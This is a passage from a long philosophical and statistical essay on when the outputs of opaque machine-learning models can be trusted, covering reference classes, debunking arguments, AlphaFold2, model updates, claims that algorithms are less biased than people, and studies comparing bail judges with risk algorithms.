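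| Class | Patients tested | Correct results | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 2,000 | 1,880 | 94% |
| Over 70 | 400 | 368 | 92% |
| Portable machine | 300 | 246 | 82% |
| Over 70 and portable machine | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| Over 70, portable machine and part of a lung removed | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Every figure is correct, but they imply different degrees of belief in her result. The people in the last row are the most like her, but there are only two. More testing helps only up to a point, because 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient define more than a million classes (2²⁰), so the doctor has to decide which facts matter.

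An account of training can help with that decision. Suppose it shows that the portable X-rays in the training data came almost entirely from intensive care, where most patients had pneumonia. The model may then have learned to treat signs of a portable machine as signs of the disease. The doctor would have good reason to consider the machine and to check how often a "pneumonia" result from a portable X-ray is correct. There would be much less reason to consider the woman's age. If the account also showed that nobody in the training data had had lung surgery, even the 82% might be too optimistic for her.

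The hospital could have discovered the problem with portable machines by testing alone, but it could not have measured the success rate for a kind of case that had not yet appeared. Dragonflies have a similar difficulty. As Smart and colleagues mention, they find water by the polarised light it reflects, but oil polarises light more strongly, so they land in pools of oil and get stuck.

Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but also returns "Covid" for patients with SARS, another viral lung disease. Suppose it returns "Covid" for 95% of people with either disease and 2% of everyone else. Among 200 Covid patients and 800 people with neither disease, it gives 206 positive results, and 190 of them (92%) are correct. If 200 of those 800 people had SARS instead, it would give 392 positive results, and 190 of them (48%) would be correct.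 A doctor who knew that the training data contained no other lung infections would have reason to doubt the results as soon as SARS appeared, before anyone had collected new test cases.

Acting on an output can also move a person out of the group for which it was accurate. Durán describes a model, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that gave low risk scores to pneumonia patients with asthma. The scores fitted the records because hospitals had given these patients extra care, which kept their risk low. A hospital that sent them home because of their scores would remove that care.

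For language models, the training data may define the relevant class. In the earlier archive example, someone with a single document would need to know whether it was in the training data to tell which error rate applies.

The knowledge condition has the same problem, because whether a belief could easily have been false depends on which alternatives count as similar. Vandenburgh suggests counting alternatives that are likely enough given the model's output. But estimating that likelihood also requires choosing a class of cases. A right to contest decisions at least lets people argue that they do not belong to the class a model's track record is based on, if they can find out what that class was.

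Even a complete account of training would not settle how a particular model will respond to unfamiliar cases, as D'Amour and colleagues' experiments showed, though it can suggest which differences between cases deserve attention.

### When a belief's origin undermines it

Learning where a belief came from is sometimes a reason to give it up. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a person who discovers that a pill caused their belief about who won the Battle of Waterloo. The belief may still be true, but the person no longer has a reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced the same belief whoever had won. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

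A debunking argument about a model would start with a user who believes something only because the model returned it. The next premise is that training would have led the model to return the same output whether or not it was true. If a source's outputs don't depend on what is true, they don't support a belief, so the user should give up the belief unless other evidence supports it.

The claim that training would have produced the same output whether or not it was true needs evidence. Showing that training shaped the output is not enough, because training shapes every output. The claim holds for a language model's guess at an obscure birthday, but it fails when the output would have changed with the fact. If an output depends partly on the fact and partly on the training, its origin is a reason to be less confident in the belief, but not to give it up.

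Users of undocumented models cannot rule out that the outputs do not depend on the truth, but unlike the person who took the pill, they have not learned that this is so. If being unable to rule it out were enough to undermine a belief, people would have to give up much of what they know, because they can seldom trace where they learned it. Still, shortcuts are common enough in learned models that the possibility is worth taking seriously.

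A small calculation shows how much it might matter. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that a model's answers to some kind of yes-or-no question are right 90% of the time, and a 20% chance that they are no better than coin tosses. The user's confidence in the next answer should be

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

Now the user checks 20 fresh cases, and the model gets 18 right. A model with 90% accuracy has a 28.5% chance of getting exactly 18 right, compared with about 0.018% for coin tosses. The odds that the model is no better than a coin therefore fall from 1:4 to about 1:6,300, and the user's confidence that the next answer is right rises to almost 90%.

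Independent checks can therefore restore the belief even if the user learns nothing about the training, but they must use the right kind of case. Another 20 portraits from the same websites and police files would have been a poor check on Wu and Zhang's classifier, because it would probably have done well on them even if it failed on portraits from other sources.

### Trust between scientists and the AlphaFold2 case

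Scientists also depend on results they cannot check themselves. This leads Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, to a different worry about opaque models. She starts from the widely held view that researchers in large collaborations must trust each other. Trust in this sense is more than reliance, and it is appropriate only towards someone who can take responsibility and who could betray that trust.

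Ordinary instruments fit this picture because scientists who don't understand them can trust the people who do. Koskinen argues that no such people exist for some AI models, because nobody can follow everything relevant in the computation. One of her examples is a small printed patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers into labeling almost any scene that contains it "toaster". It isn't entirely clear why the patch works. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how scientists can depend on such models. In her view, computational reliabilism describes current practice well but leaves out responsibility.

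Peters (2024) argues in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that responsibility does not require full understanding. Parents are responsible for a three-year-old without knowing everything that goes on in the child's brain. Researchers do not fully understand their own thinking either, yet they can take responsibility for their conclusions. Peters thinks it is enough that developers can design, monitor and control a model so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably.

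The comparison with researchers is better than the one with parents. A parent may have to pay for a window that a child breaks, but that does not enable the parent to vouch for what the child says. Koskinen anticipates part of the comparison with researchers when she points out that scientists expect reasons that others can examine, and do not accept a claim because of what happened in a colleague's head. An opaque model may not supply such reasons. Peters answers that people's stated reasons are often reconstructed afterward, and that tests and audits can control models much as peer review and training control researchers.

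Ortmann (2025) gives a counterexample from scientific practice in *Of Opaque Oracles*. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind model, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on it without anyone understanding all that it learned, as long as trustworthy researchers have properly tested its reliability for the use in question, in which case the scientists are trusting those researchers.

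The main test of AlphaFold2 was CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the model could not have memorised the answers. In the 2020 round, it predicted 70 of nearly 100 structures as accurately as experimental methods, according to The Decoder. Kryshtafovych (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, describes that round as having largely solved structure prediction for single protein chains.

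The restriction to single chains matters because a biologist who applied that record to structures of several chains would be relying on the wrong class of predictions. AlphaFold2 also estimates the accuracy of each prediction, and Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin point out that in the next round these estimates varied for structures of several chains whose actual quality was very similar.

Ortmann's example is a good answer to Koskinen on whether scientists may rely on a model that nobody fully understands, but it is less useful as a defence of undocumented models. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 mainly on a public archive of protein structures and later published its code and parameters, so biologists can compare a new protein with those in the training data. The CASP result, however, would have been equally good evidence if DeepMind had kept the training data, code and parameters secret.

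Another dispute is whether an untested prediction counts as scientific knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they follow from established principles, and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper keeps the first two and rejects the third.

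### Opaque methods with outside checks

Opacity matters little when people can check an output independently. Anyone can confirm the proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them, no matter how a computer found them. Duede makes this point about scientific models, and Koskinen agrees that opacity is harmless if scientists use a model to suggest a hypothesis and then justify the hypothesis separately.

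In 2020 researchers used an AI system from the company BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Clinical trials later found that it reduced deaths among patients in hospital. Doctors who prescribe it now rely on the trials, and would have the same reason to prescribe it if it had been identified some other way.

Checking is harder when nobody can observe the answer directly. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, consider the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow in 2019. The data are so sparse that they fit many different images, and researchers need further assumptions to choose between them.

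Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can still use opaque models under certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers must track any bias that their design choices introduce. They should also test the model on objects that other methods have already studied. For new kinds of observation, where this is impossible, they should look for agreement with independent methods.

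The condition on training data addresses a failure seen with simulated galaxies. Researchers trained a model to estimate how much matter a universe contains from the properties of a single galaxy. It was accurate to within about 10% on galaxies from the family of simulations it was trained on, but it did not work on galaxies from another.

Knowing how a model was trained also helps to show whether two methods are independent. Researchers used a method called PRIMO to make a sharper version of the 2019 image from the same observations. They had trained it on simulated black holes whose assumed mass came partly from the team's 2019 analysis. Agreement between the two images is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if PRIMO had used nothing from the earlier work, but someone who saw only the images could not have known this.

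### Models that change after the test

A track record may also describe a model that is no longer in use. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters one patient's details and accepts the model's diagnosis. After an update, the doctor sees a second patient who is like the first in every relevant respect, and the model returns a different diagnosis. If even experts cannot explain why the two versions differ, the model has what Hatherley calls update opacity. Two hospitals' copies of a model can disagree in the same way if the hospitals update them separately.

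When an old and a new version of a model disagree, the new version's better average does not settle which diagnosis to believe. Suppose the old version was right about 900 of 1,000 test patients and the new one is right about 930. The new version might have corrected 75 errors and introduced 45 new ones. Developers can report a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct outputs that the new version also gets right, which here is 855 out of 900, or 95%. A doctor who had learned when to rely on the old version could be misled by the 45 new errors.

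Human experts change their minds too, often without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, whereas a model's explanations may not reflect how it reached its output. With each update, developers could publish a note describing changes in the training data and the model's accuracy. These notes would help users decide what to retest but would rarely explain a particular diagnosis.

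The obvious reliabilist response is to treat each version as a new algorithm and test it again. A hospital can rerun both versions on the same trusted cases, if it has kept those cases out of the training data. This becomes expensive when updates are frequent, and it is impossible if the provider replaces the model without notice. Refusing updates is risky because the old version may become less accurate as patients and equipment change.

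## The arguments that machines are less biased than people

A hospital that rejects an opaque model still has to diagnose its patients, and it will usually rely on doctors whose reasoning is also hard to inspect. Many defenders of learned models therefore argue that a model is less biased than the people it would replace. Their reasons are that machines lack prejudice and are consistent, that formulas have outperformed experts, and that software is easy to test and repair.

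### No prejudice and no bad days

The simplest argument is that emotions, prejudices and bad days bias people's judgments, and a machine has none of these, so its judgments are unbiased. Wu and Zhang made this argument for their classifier of criminal faces, which they said had "no emotions, no biases whatsoever due to past experience, race, religion" and no fatigue after a poor night's sleep.

A machine without motives can still be biased, because motives are only one source of error. A bathroom scale can read two kilograms too heavy simply because it is miscalibrated. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) recalls a portrait of his family taken at a department store soon after they moved from India to Los Angeles. The prints showed little of their faces except teeth and the whites of their eyes, because the manufacturer had calibrated the equipment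 for white skin. This was discriminatory bias without a motive, since the equipment worked worse for his family than for white customers.

Wu and Zhang's classifier could go wrong in the same way, without anyone intending it. Such research has reported high accuracy, up to 97% in one case. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) attributes this accuracy to collections in which the labels coincided with other differences between the photographs.

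A better version of the argument makes the claim depend on the algorithm's design and data. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* argues that if developers get the objective and the data right, an algorithm at least removes the bias of an unstructured human decision, because it has no hidden agenda. Bagaric, Hunter and Stobbs (2020), in *Erasing the Bias Against Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Future Criminality*, hold that an algorithm cannot have a racist orientation if neither its formula nor its data encodes racism. Wu and Zhang retreated to a similar position when they answered their critics, claiming that algorithms are more objective where the labels are free of human bias.

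The argument now depends mostly on the condition, which is harder to meet than it sounds and which the user of an undocumented model cannot check. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* imagines a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only those who interviewed badly. If interviews partly predict later performance, the manager's bias will cause a model trained on the firm's employees to underestimate female applicants, even if every performance record is accurate. This is a case of selective labels, which are outcomes recorded only for cases on which an earlier decision went one way.

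Leaving race or sex out of the inputs does not meet the condition either. Bagaric and colleagues concede that a formula that treats a university degree as a sign of low risk could work against African Americans. Sometimes leaving out race increases the bias. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than for equally able white ones. A model can learn from past college grades that Black students do better than their letters suggest, and adjust its predictions, but it has no direct way to do this without race as an input.

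The argument is partly right. A lender's model won't approve a loan because the applicant is an old friend, or refuse one because it is nearly lunchtime. These are real advantages over a loan officer, and we can see them without knowing how the model was trained, but they don't show that its predictions are right.

### Consistency and total error

Some people favor machine judgment because it is consistent. They reason that errors of judgment consist of bias and noise, and that a model which always returns the same output for the same input has no noise. They conclude that such a model can be more accurate than people even if it is no less biased.

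Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein develop this idea in their book *Noise*. Take many judgments of one case, and write the error in each as b + u, where b is the average error and u is what remains, which averages zero. The squared error is b² + 2bu + u². The middle term disappears on average, leaving

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. The next table applies this to invented figures for a group of people and a model.

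| | Average error | Scatter | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 6 | 4 + 36 = 40 |
| Model | 4 | 0 | 16 + 0 = 16 |

The model is much more accurate than the people but also twice as biased. Consistency and bias are separate terms in the equation, so the model's consistency doesn't show that it is less biased.

Sunstein (2022) makes this argument cautiously in *Governing by Algorithm?*, whose subtitle claims only "(Potentially) Less Bias". A later lecture, published on the Blog of the APA as *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, says that an algorithm for bail decisions outperforms judges because "it is less biased, and it is not at all noisy". The claim that it is less biased relies on evidence about one particular bias, the judges' habit of giving too much weight to the current charge. Consistency alone would not show that the algorithm is less biased. Sunstein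 also acknowledges, in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* on Oxford Law Blogs, that people could build algorithms that display the same cognitive biases.

A model trained to imitate judges will tend to learn the biases they share but not the random variation in their decisions. That can still be an improvement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe research in which a model trained to predict judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did.

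People can reduce their noise too. The average of n independent judgments has a mean squared error of bias² + noise²/n. With the figures above, three people together would have an error of 4 + 12 = 16, the same as the model, and four would have an error of 13. But if the model's error is 4 in every case, a small validation sample would reveal it, and subtracting 4 from each output would remove it. So the comparison depends partly on whether it is easier to get more opinions or to correct the model.

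According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' review, *Noise* divides noise into three kinds. Some judges are harsher than others overall (level noise), judges differ in how they respond to particular kinds of case (pattern noise), and the same judge varies with mood or the weather (occasion noise). Using one model everywhere removes all three, but it also repeats the same errors everywhere. A defendant might avoid a harsh judge by luck, but couldn't avoid a harsh model that every court uses. The choice of model can also be arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers differed only in their random seed but sometimes disagreed.

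A consistent model can also discriminate consistently. Suppose the model in the table overstates the risk by 8 points for half of the population and is exactly right for the other half. Its average error is still 4, and its mean squared error is (64 + 0)/2 = 32, lower than the people's 40. If the people's errors do not depend on the group, replacing the people with this model improves accuracy but creates an eight-point gap in average error between the groups.

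*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law review notice, criticizes *Noise* for treating algorithms in less depth than its other subjects. The premise that algorithms have no noise is false for language models that choose words partly at random.

### A century of formulas against experts

The argument with the most evidence is historical. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared experts' predictions with those of fixed rules that combine recorded facts, and the rules have usually done at least as well. A learned model is such a rule, so the argument is that it will probably be at least as accurate as an expert on the same kind of task.

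In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published the earliest known comparison of statistical and human predictions. He listed 21 facts about men paroled from Illinois prisons, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many were favourable for each man. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that the count was right about 86% of the men it marked as likely to keep to their parole and 51% of those it marked as likely to violate it. One prison psychiatrist scored 85% and 30%, and another 80% and 51%. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) instead gives the psychiatrists a slight advantage in predicting success. In both accounts, the count produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left some undecided.

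In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing statistical predictions with experts' predictions and found that the statistical method equalled or beat the experts in essentially all of them. In one, from 1941, psychiatrists and a 30-item scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The published figures for 343 patients imply that the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. The scale's items were partly psychiatrists' impressions, so the difference lay mainly in how the two methods combined the information.

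Two later reviews covered many more comparisons. Grove and Meehl describe the first, and Recht reports the second, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues.

| Review | Formula clearly better | About equal | Expert clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 136 studies | 64 (47%) | 64 (47%) | 8 (6%) |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 48 predictions | 52% | 38% | 10% |

In the first review, "clearly better" meant a difference such as 60% correct versus 50%. The experts' training and experience made little difference. They always had all the information the formula used, and in most of the studies they had more. The eight studies that favoured experts had no obvious feature in common.

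The typical advantage is modest, however. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey of several fields that found an average effect of d = 0.12, small by the usual standards. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded from a limited number of studies that such rules are "rarely superior to clinical judgment". Rules that missed fewer cases of disease generally raised more false alarms, and vice versa.

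Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition once researchers score predictions by their average. Suppose 30% of the people with a certain record reoffend. A forecaster gives each of them a probability p, and the penalty is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 for people who reoffend and 0 for the rest. The average penalty is

0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.21

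which is smallest when p is 0.3, the rate in the group. An expert who gives half of these people 10% and the other half 50%, with no real insight into which is which, has an average penalty of 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the cost of noise.

But suppose the expert has noticed something outside the record, and the two halves really do reoffend at rates of 10% and 50%. The expert's average penalty is then 0.17, and a formula that uses only the record cannot get below 0.21. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula.

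*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) suggests that such unrecorded information may help explain why people still make most high-stakes predictions. Meehl answered that experts' exceptions should be scored too, for example by counting how often a doctor is right when saying that a patient is different. The studies in which experts had extra information and still did no better suggest that they often see exceptions where there are none, though how often probably varies with the task.

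Inferring from this history that a particular undocumented model can be trusted is risky, because the studies compared experts with rules that researchers had specified and tested on known outcomes. Epic's sepsis model was also a statistical rule, but hospitals that expected it to perform well because of Meehl's review would have been disappointed. Recht limits the case for formulas to questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable information, and warns that rules become outdated as populations change. Some medical risk scores stay the same for decades, although they lose their value within years.

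Newer evidence from the courts is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools for pretrial decisions. Given a random person who went on to reoffend or miss court and a random person who did not, the tools ranked the first as higher risk between 64% and 73% of the time. This is better than the 50% expected by chance but leaves many errors. The tools outperformed people in some comparisons but not others.

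Even clearly higher accuracy would not show that a model is less discriminatory than people, partly because accuracy is measured against a label, and many of these studies count a new arrest as reoffending. In the earlier example of two districts with equal offending but unequal policing, a model that assigned arrest risks of 3% and 1% would score better than a judge who correctly treated the districts alike, because the model had learned where the police patrol.

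Overall accuracy limits how large a gap between groups can be, but the court tools make enough errors that large gaps are still possible. Of 11 studies of tools used before trial, most found them about equally predictive across racial and ethnic groups, but three found them less predictive for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that other measures of fairness might have led to a different conclusion.

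### Testing and repairing a model

Mullainathan's column argues that discrimination should be easier to find and correct in a model than in a person. An investigator can run a model on any number of cases, change one detail at a time, and record what happens. Once the investigator finds a bias, a developer can change the model. Neither is easy with people, who may not know why they decided as they did and who seldom change on request.

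Mullainathan contrasts two studies he worked on. In the first, published in 2004, the researchers answered job advertisements with invented résumés, half of them under distinctively Black names. They collected advertisements every day, faxed the applications and set up voicemail for the replies. The work took months and showed that a white-sounding name brought 50% more invitations to interview, but not which firms discriminated. The second was Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health algorithm, which Mullainathan likens to asking the algorithm hundreds of thousands of times what it would do with a patient. The algorithm's manufacturer then helped to build a less biased version.

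Mullainathan had made the argument at greater length with Kleinberg, Ludwig and Sunstein in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They distinguish the screener, the finished model that scores each person, from the trainer, the procedure that produces the screener from data and an objective. An investigator can examine the screener by running it but needs records to examine the trainer.

| Task | What the investigator needs |
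|---|---|
| See whether an output changes when one input changes | The ability to run the model |
| Compare average scores between groups | The same, plus a representative set of cases |
| Check whether people with equal scores have equal needs | The same, plus trusted data on need |
| Judge whether the developer chose a reasonable thing to predict | The objective and labels |
| Find out whether past decisions skewed the examples | The training data and how people selected them |
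| Detect a developer who deliberately trained the model badly | Everything necessary to repeat the training |
| Correct the model's average error | The model's outputs and a validation sample |
| Retrain it with a better label | The training data, with the new label attached |

The researchers in the health study needed more than queries. They found the racial gap using medical records, and they had to know the model's objective to trace the gap to the cost label. A hospital that did not know the objective could not have known that the remedy was a new label. It could have lowered the threshold for Black patients instead, but treating patients differently by race might have created a legal problem.

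Simple queries can also mislead. If race is not an input, an investigator cannot change it and compare the outputs, but the model may still use an address or a school correlated with race. Examining the trainer is not enough either. D'Amour and colleagues' language models relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees despite having the same data and objective, which complicates the description in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* of the screener as the mechanical result of the choices behind it. An investigator therefore needs the records to find causes, but also has to test the finished model to measure effects.

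The four proponents accept much of this. They say the benefits depend on laws requiring companies to store training data and make it available for examination, and that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. Mullainathan also called for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and wrote in 2019 that the necessary regulation did not exist. When there is no account of how a model was trained, the argument therefore supports only the tasks in the table that need no records.

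Critics reply that a bias that can be repaired may never be, because someone has to look for it, recognise it and pay to correct it, and the company that owns the model may have little reason to do any of these. Fortune (2019) reported on a study of 19 companies that sell hiring software. The study's lead investigator, Manish Raghavan, said that vendors point to rising diversity among their customers' recruits, but that recommending more people does not guarantee recommending the right ones. A repair that works in one place may also fail in another, as the corrections to medical imaging models did at new hospitals.

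Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) called people who share Mullainathan's view "bias-fixers" and their opponents, who think AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions, "bias-blockers". The objection about repair does not by itself justify a ban, because the people who would decide instead may be just as biased and harder to correct. In Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, Mullainathan says that each discovery of a biased algorithm should make us worry even more about human decisions. This inference is fair when the bias came from records of those decisions, but less convincing when the developer introduced it, as when a company uses cost as a label for need.

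A biased model can affect everyone its customers assess, whereas a prejudiced manager affects only the applicants to one firm. This reach also makes a successful fix more valuable, since one update can correct thousands of decisions that would otherwise require changing many people's minds.

*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, an annotated reading list, also defends risk formulas on the grounds that, even if they are no fairer or more accurate than judges, they are more explicit and public, so citizens can control them and improve them over time. That was true of Burgess's count of 21 facts, which anyone could have copied onto paper, but it is less true of COMPAS, which some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The company that sells COMPAS publishes little about how it works, so researchers have had to try to reconstruct its method.

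## Comparisons of models and people on the same decisions

Researchers can only find out whether a particular model is more accurate, or less discriminatory, than the judges, lenders or recruiters it would replace by comparing them, and a fair comparison is hard to arrange. The model and the people need to decide the same cases, because whichever side gets easier ones will look better. They also need the same information, unless the aim is to measure the value of extra information. Researchers have to score both against the same outcome and at the same approval rate, since a lender can avoid nearly all bad loans by approving almost nobody. They also need to know what would have happened to the people who were turned away, which usually cannot be observed.

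### Missing outcomes in bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. Researchers like to study these decisions because the law in many places allows the judge to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another offence. A judge who passes sentence also weighs punishment and deterrence, so a harsh sentence does not necessarily mean the judge expects the defendant to commit more crimes.

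Bail records have selective labels, because they show only whether released defendants missed court. Suppose that 10% of the released men with a certain criminal record fail to appear. If the judge chose whom to release at random, the jailed men with the same record would have failed to appear at about the same rate. But if the judge jailed the ones who said they would never come back, their rate might have been 50%. A researcher who assumed 10% for both groups would then greatly overestimate the performance of a model that recommended releasing them all.

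Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in Virginia by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who had to assume that jailed offenders would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same risk score. Stevenson and Doleac found that following the score would have shortened sentences and slightly raised reoffending. The rise in reoffending could be larger than they estimated if judges had noticed dangers that the score missed.

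### Lenient and strict judges

Many courts assign bail cases by rota, so defendants are matched with judges almost at random. Two judges on the same rota therefore see similar defendants, even if one releases many more. Researchers can use this to test a model without guessing any outcomes.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, and 180 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 800, and 152 miss court. A researcher has the model pick the 100 defendants it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 900, whose behaviour is on record. If 45 of those 100 missed court, jailing them would have left 800 released defendants and 135 missed appearances, compared with the strict judge's 152.

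| | Released | Missed court | Share of released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Strict judge | 800 | 152 | 19% |
| Lenient judge, with 100 more jailed by the model | 800 | 135 | 16.9% |

The strict judge and the model each jail 100 more people than the lenient judge, but the strict judge prevents 28 missed appearances and the model prevents 45. The method works because the model jails only people whom a judge had released.

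For the same reason, it can't show what would happen if the model released someone whom the lenient judge had jailed. The model's result also includes the lenient judge's first 100 jailings. If that judge was unusually good at spotting dangers that the records omit, some of the model's apparent success is due to the judge. The comparison is fair only if lenient and strict judges are about equally good at spotting such dangers.

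In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues compared a model with judges on bail decisions in New York City. They also simulated having the model make every release decision. It could have reduced crime, which here mainly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime.

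These headline figures require stronger assumptions than the comparison of two judges, because the simulated model released some people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, and nobody observed how those people would have behaved if released. The team repeated the simulation under different assumptions about what the judges had seen in them, and the model still had an advantage.

The study also found that judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. The judges tended to release high-risk people if the current charge was minor and jail low-risk people if it was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people at every level of predicted risk, rather than just the next riskiest defendants after those a lenient judge would jail.

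Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes when predicting risk. Replacing the judges' decisions only where they made these mistakes was an improvement, but the benefit of replacing all their decisions depended on how much weight a policymaker gave to jailing people and to missed appearances. This is a good reason not to read the 24.7% as a case for automating every bail decision.

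### Judges who override an algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues compared a model with judges who hadn't seen its predictions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who receive an algorithm's advice and may ignore it. Its data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020.

The algorithm recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of them and jailed 12% of those the algorithm would have released. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that also listed facts the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. The researchers could read the same reports, so they knew most of what the judges knew.

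The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. It took the share of the judge's released defendants who committed misconduct, meaning that they missed court or were arrested again, and compared it with what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. Using the same release rate for both separates predictive skill from leniency. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but prefers to release more people will have exactly the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

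The algorithm's misconduct rate takes some work to estimate because judges jailed some of the people it would have released. Suppose the algorithm would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. The researcher compares what happened to this group under different judges. The figures below are invented.

| Judge | Share of the low-score group released | Misconduct among those released |
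|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 10.4% |
| B | 90% | 11.0% |
| C | 96% | 11.6% |
| Extended to full release | 100% | 12.0% |

Misconduct rises by 0.1 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in the release rate. Extending this line gives an estimated misconduct rate of 12% if everyone in the group were released. A judge who releases 80% of all defendants and sees misconduct in 14% of them therefore does two percentage points worse than the algorithm.

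The last step, from 96% to 100%, is the weak one because it relies on the straight line. Without that line, the researcher would know only that somewhere between none and all of the 4% whom judge C jailed would have committed misconduct if released. The algorithm's rate could then be anywhere from 11.1% to 15.1%, so the judge with a 14% rate might be better or worse than the algorithm. This range stays narrow when the data include very lenient judges.

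Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at the same release rate. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the other judges beyond that point, at least 87% still did worse. The result also held when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or the estimated social cost of each kind of misconduct.

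They also report that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The estimated rate for all defendants, had everyone been released, is 14.7%, which implies that only about 9% of the jailed would have committed misconduct. But that estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and if the true rate were 15.9%, the jailed and the released would be equally risky, as they would be on average under random release.

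The better judges show that the extra facts in the reports were useful. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar recorded facts. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants soon after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail.

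A court could not easily limit overrides to the good judges, because the estimates for individual judges are noisy, and experience, politics and legal training did not predict performance. The only clear pattern was that former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. A judge's results in the first half of the period helped predict their results in the second half, so a court that kept records could learn something over time about which judges perform better.

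### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,891 cases from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history, and a recommendation to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature.

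Random assignment makes it possible to compare the judge's errors with and without the score, even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose 1,000 defendants fall in each group, and let U be the number in a group who would behave if released on a signature. The judge makes an error by demanding cash from one of these people or by releasing someone who then commits misconduct:

errors = (U − released who behaved) + released who did not

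Suppose that without the score, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 600 behave and 150 don't. If U people in the group would behave when released, the judge has wrongly detained U − 600 and wrongly released 150, for a total of U − 450 errors. With the score, the judge releases 740 people from a second group, of whom 595 behave and 145 don't, which again gives U − 450 errors. U is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one total from the other.

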